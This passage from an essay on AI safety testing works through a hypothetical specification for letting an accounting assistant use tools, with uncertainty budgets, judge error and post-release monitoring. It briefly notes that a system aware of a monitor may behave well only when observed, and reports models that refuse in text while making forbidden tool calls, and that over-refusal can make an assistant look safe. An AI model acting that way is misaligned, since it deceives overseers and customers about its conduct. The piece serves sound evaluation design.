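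Companies may also have little reason to monitor their systems. Participants said that customers have to be willing to pay for monitoring and that companies lack incentives to report incidents. Rao and colleagues also list deceptive behaviour as a barrier, since a system that knows about the monitor may behave well only where the monitor can observe it. A sealed audit solves part of this problem by keeping the choice of cases secret, but it doesn't help with actions that leave no trace in the records the judge receives.

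## A complete specification, worked through

A hypothetical company sells accounting firms an assistant that has so far only chatted. The company wants to let it search client files, send e-mails and enter payments, and the draft announcement claims that "the assistant remains robust when given tools". The test results are also invented, but the arithmetic would be the same for a real product.

No test could refute the announcement, because it specifies no behaviour, comparison or limit. Customers have good reason to want a claim that can be tested. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models matching harmful requests with and without tools, in finance, healthcare, education and law. Between 10% and 52% of the requests that a model refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when it had ordinary access to tools.

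### The wording

The company could replace its sentence with this specification:

1. The specification covers requests for help with invoice fraud, tax evasion or access to another client's data. A response fails if its text gives help that someone could act on, or if the assistant makes a tool call on the attached list of forbidden actions, even if the text refuses.
2. The company draws its test requests at random from a secret pool. A named judge model with fixed instructions grades every response.
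3. The reference condition is version 4.2 of the assistant, chatting in English with its standard system prompt and no tools.
4. The declared condition is the same, but with file search, e-mail and payment entry switched on.
5. The true failure rate with tools is at most 2 percentage points higher than in chat.
6. The company must show this with 95% confidence (one-sided), using 2,000 requests in each condition. Let d be the measured rise and u its standard uncertainty. The assistant passes if d + 1.645u is at most 2, and fails if d − 1.645u is at least 2. Any other result is inconclusive. The tools then stay off, and the company may run one larger test with new requests.
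7. A pass expires after six months, or immediately if the company changes the model, the system prompt or the tools.

The first clause counts actions as well as words because the two can differ. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models, and all six sometimes refused in text while carrying out the forbidden action with a tool. There were 219 such cases even when the system prompt stressed safety.

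The system prompt has to stay fixed because it can change the result substantially. Gupta and colleagues found that, with a neutral system prompt, Gemma 3 27B made unsafe calls for 25% of the requests it had refused in chat, compared with 3% when the prompt stressed safety. Mistral 7B's rate rose from 25% to 49% when the prompt encouraged it to use tools.

The judge matters just as much. Gringras found that scoring refusals by keywords instead of with a judge model would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. Fixed rules for scoring tool calls are more consistent but can also be wrong. The rules that Gupta and colleagues wrote flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of runs with harmless requests, depending on the model. If those were false alarms, they would occur only in the condition with tools, so they wouldn't cancel out of the comparison and could use up the whole 2-point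 margin.

The company needs a separate limit on over-refusal, because an assistant can look safe by rarely using its tools. Command R 7B had the lowest rate of unsafe calls of the models, but it called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also called tools for only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama 3.1 70B.

### The first verdict

The company runs the test. In chat, 36 of 2,000 responses fail, or 1.8%. With tools, 60 of another 2,000 fail, or 3.0%. The measured rise is 1.2 points, and its sampling error is

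√(0.018 × 0.982/2,000 + 0.030 × 0.970/2,000) = 0.0048,

or 0.48 points. The upper bound is 1.2 + 1.645 × 0.48, which is just under 2.0, so the assistant seems to pass. It was very close. With 61 failures instead of 60, the bound would have been 2.05.

But clause 6 asks for the whole uncertainty, and this calculation covers only the luck of the sample. In a pilot, several judge models graded the same responses, and their estimates of the rise differed with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. This is the part of the judge's error that doesn't cancel, perhaps because some judges are better than others at following a long record of tool calls. Rewording the requests adds another 0.3 points. The errors are independent, so the company combines them as in any uncertainty budget:

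u = √(0.48² + 0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.70 points.

The upper bound is now 1.2 + 1.645 × 0.70 = 2.34 points, which is above the 2-point limit, so the assistant doesn't pass. It doesn't fail either, because the lower bound, 0.06, is below the limit. The conformance probability is Φ((2 − 1.2)/0.70), or about 87%. With this much uncertainty, the assistant passes if the measured rise is at most about 0.86 points, fails if it is at least 3.14, and gets an inconclusive result in between.

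ISO's guidelines on checking conformity, *Statistical methods*, give no rules for what to do after an inconclusive result, so clause 6 specifies that the tools stay off.

### What would settle it

Testing more requests can't be enough here, because even with an unlimited number, the errors from the judge and the wording would leave an uncertainty of 0.5 points. If the measured rise stayed at 1.2, the upper bound would be 2.02. Using four judges instead of one, with the original 4,000 responses, would lower the bound only to 2.19.

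Doing both works. The company tests 8,000 requests in each condition and averages the results of four judges:

| | First test | Larger test |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error (points) | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Differences between judges | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Wording of the requests | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Combined standard uncertainty | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Upper bound, if the rise is 1.2 | 2.34 | 1.91 |
| Conformance probability | 87% | 97% |
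| Verdict | Inconclusive | Pass |

The larger test takes 64,000 verdicts instead of 4,000. Wording is now the largest source of error, so any further money should go toward more versions of each request.

The measured rise may not stay at 1.2 in the larger test, where the pass mark is about 1.29. An assistant whose true rise is exactly 1.2 has only about a 58% chance of passing. For an 80% chance, the true rise would have to be about 0.9 or less. Making the assistant safer might take less work than continuing to measure it.

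If the four judges make the same mistakes, they are also equivalent to fewer than four independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine judge models had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. With the same correlation, four judges are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and the upper bound in the larger test rises from 1.91 to 1.998. That study measured errors on individual items in a different task, so the correlation here could be higher or lower.

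The multiplier of 1.645 may also be slightly too small, because it assumes that the company knows the size of each error exactly. JCGM gives the example of a laboratory that tests for nandrolone, a banned growth promoter in livestock. The laboratory uses 1.83 because it estimated its measurement error from only ten samples. With that multiplier, the bound in the larger test would be 1.99 for independent judges and 2.09 for correlated ones. A bound of 2.09 would make the result inconclusive again. The company should decide how to handle both problems before the larger test, since afterwards it will know which choice gives a pass.

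A larger test also gives the assistant a second chance to pass. If the true rise is exactly 2 points, the assistant has a 5% chance of passing the first test and a 90% chance of an inconclusive result, which leads to the larger test and another 5% chance of passing. Its total chance of passing is therefore about 9.5%. To keep the total to 5%, the company could allow a 2.5% risk in each test, which raises the multiplier to 1.96. The bound in the larger test would then be 2.05, and the tools would stay off. Clause 6 should therefore specify whether the 95% applies to each test, as in the calculations above, or to the whole procedure.

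*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes a more flexible procedure that keeps two running scores as results come in, one for evidence of a failure and one for evidence that the system is acceptable. The audit ends when either score passes a threshold, which is 20 for a risk of 5%, as in the betting game for monitoring. With a test like this, the company wouldn't have to choose the number of requests in advance, but it would still have to deal with judge error separately.

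The company could also use fewer requests by testing the same ones in both conditions, as Gupta and colleagues did. If 24 requests had failed both in chat and with tools, the sampling error in the first test would have been 0.35 points instead of 0.48, and the upper bound 2.20 instead of 2.34. The wording should be identical in both conditions if possible. Gupta and colleagues named specific tools in the requests for the tool condition, so their results combine the effect of having tools with the effect of being asked to use them.

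### Other tool configurations

So far the specification covers one set of tools. Customers may want to connect their own calendars, banks and tax software, and there could soon be hundreds of combinations. Gringras concludes that testing each configuration is a minimum requirement, which is sensible when there are six of them but hardly possible when there are 400. The company could then add a weaker clause:

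8. With 95% confidence, at least 95% of the tool configurations on the attached list would show a measured rise of no more than 2 points in a test of 4,000 requests. The company draws 59 configurations at random, and all of them must meet this condition.

The clause refers to the measured rise because 59 passes can't show that the true rise is within the limit.

The size of each test has a large effect on the chance of passing. Suppose the true rise is 1.2 points in every configuration, so the assistant deserves to pass. With 2,000 requests per configuration, it has only about a one in three chance of getting through all 59, because a single unlucky sample is enough to fail it. With 4,000 requests the chance is about 91%. (Both figures allow only for sampling error in the tests with tools.)

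The test therefore takes 59 × 4,000 = 236,000 responses and, with four judges, 944,000 verdicts. That is almost 15 times as many verdicts as the larger test of a single configuration. The company also has to set up 59 combinations of software, including some that no customer has asked for. If it settles for 90% of configurations, it needs to test only 29 and collect about half as many verdicts.

I doubt many companies would find this clause worth the money. If most customers use the same six configurations, the company could test those six thoroughly and switch the others off. Even after a successful test of 59 configurations, up to 20 of the 400 could be over the limit, and the clause provides no way to tell which.

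### Monitoring and withdrawal

The last clause takes effect after release:

9. Every week the company sends 200 new requests from the pool to the released assistant, with its tools on, and the same four judges grade the responses. Every three months an outside auditor grades a secret random sample of real sessions. The tools switch off, and the assistant goes back to chat, if the continuously valid lower bound on the failure rate with tools passes 4.1%, if the running configuration differs from the tested one, or if the pass expires. They come back only after a new pass.

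The 4.1% comes from the larger test. If 144 of 8,000 chat responses failed, the true rate in chat could be as high as about 2.1%, and the permitted rise adds 2 points. The alarm would be slow to detect a small deterioration. The company would see about six failures a week at the original rate of 3.0% and about nine at 4.5%. Telling these rates apart could easily take months, which is one reason for the six-month expiry.

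Going back to chat is a convenient fallback because the company has already tested it, though accountants would then have to enter payments themselves.

deVadoss suggests that the platform on which a system runs, rather than its developer, should operate the check that the configuration hasn't changed. This would stop the company from quietly adding a tool. The check can find only differences from what the company declared, however, and would miss a hidden assumption that had stopped being true.

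Giving the assistant tools may also change what people ask of it. Few people ask a chatbot to alter an invoice that it can't open. deVadoss calls it an open problem when a system's behaviour changes the requests it receives in this way. The outside auditor should therefore report new kinds of request as well as failures, so that the company can add them to the pool.

### Judgements the arithmetic can't make

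JCGM calls the choice of limits "business or policy decisions" that depend on the consequences of getting the product wrong. The company cannot use a formula to decide whether faster bookkeeping justifies 200 more failures in every 10,000 harmful requests.

The required conformance probability of 95% is also a choice. If the company had required only 85%, the system would have passed the first test. A lower figure could be reasonable for an assistant that drafts e-mails for a person to check, but much less reasonable for one that sends money.

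The specification also counts every failure equally. A paragraph of bad tax advice and a payment to a fraudster each add one to the total, so the failure rate could stay the same while the failures became far more harmful. The company could give payments a heavier weight or a separate limit, but someone has to decide how many bad paragraphs are as harmful as one bad payment.

The test itself relies on other, unstated judgements. Someone had to decide whether a forged invoice saved as a draft counts as a failure, and whether the requests written for the test were similar enough to what dishonest customers would really ask. The specification also limits only the rise in the failure rate, which is enough only if the 1.8% rate in chat was already acceptable.
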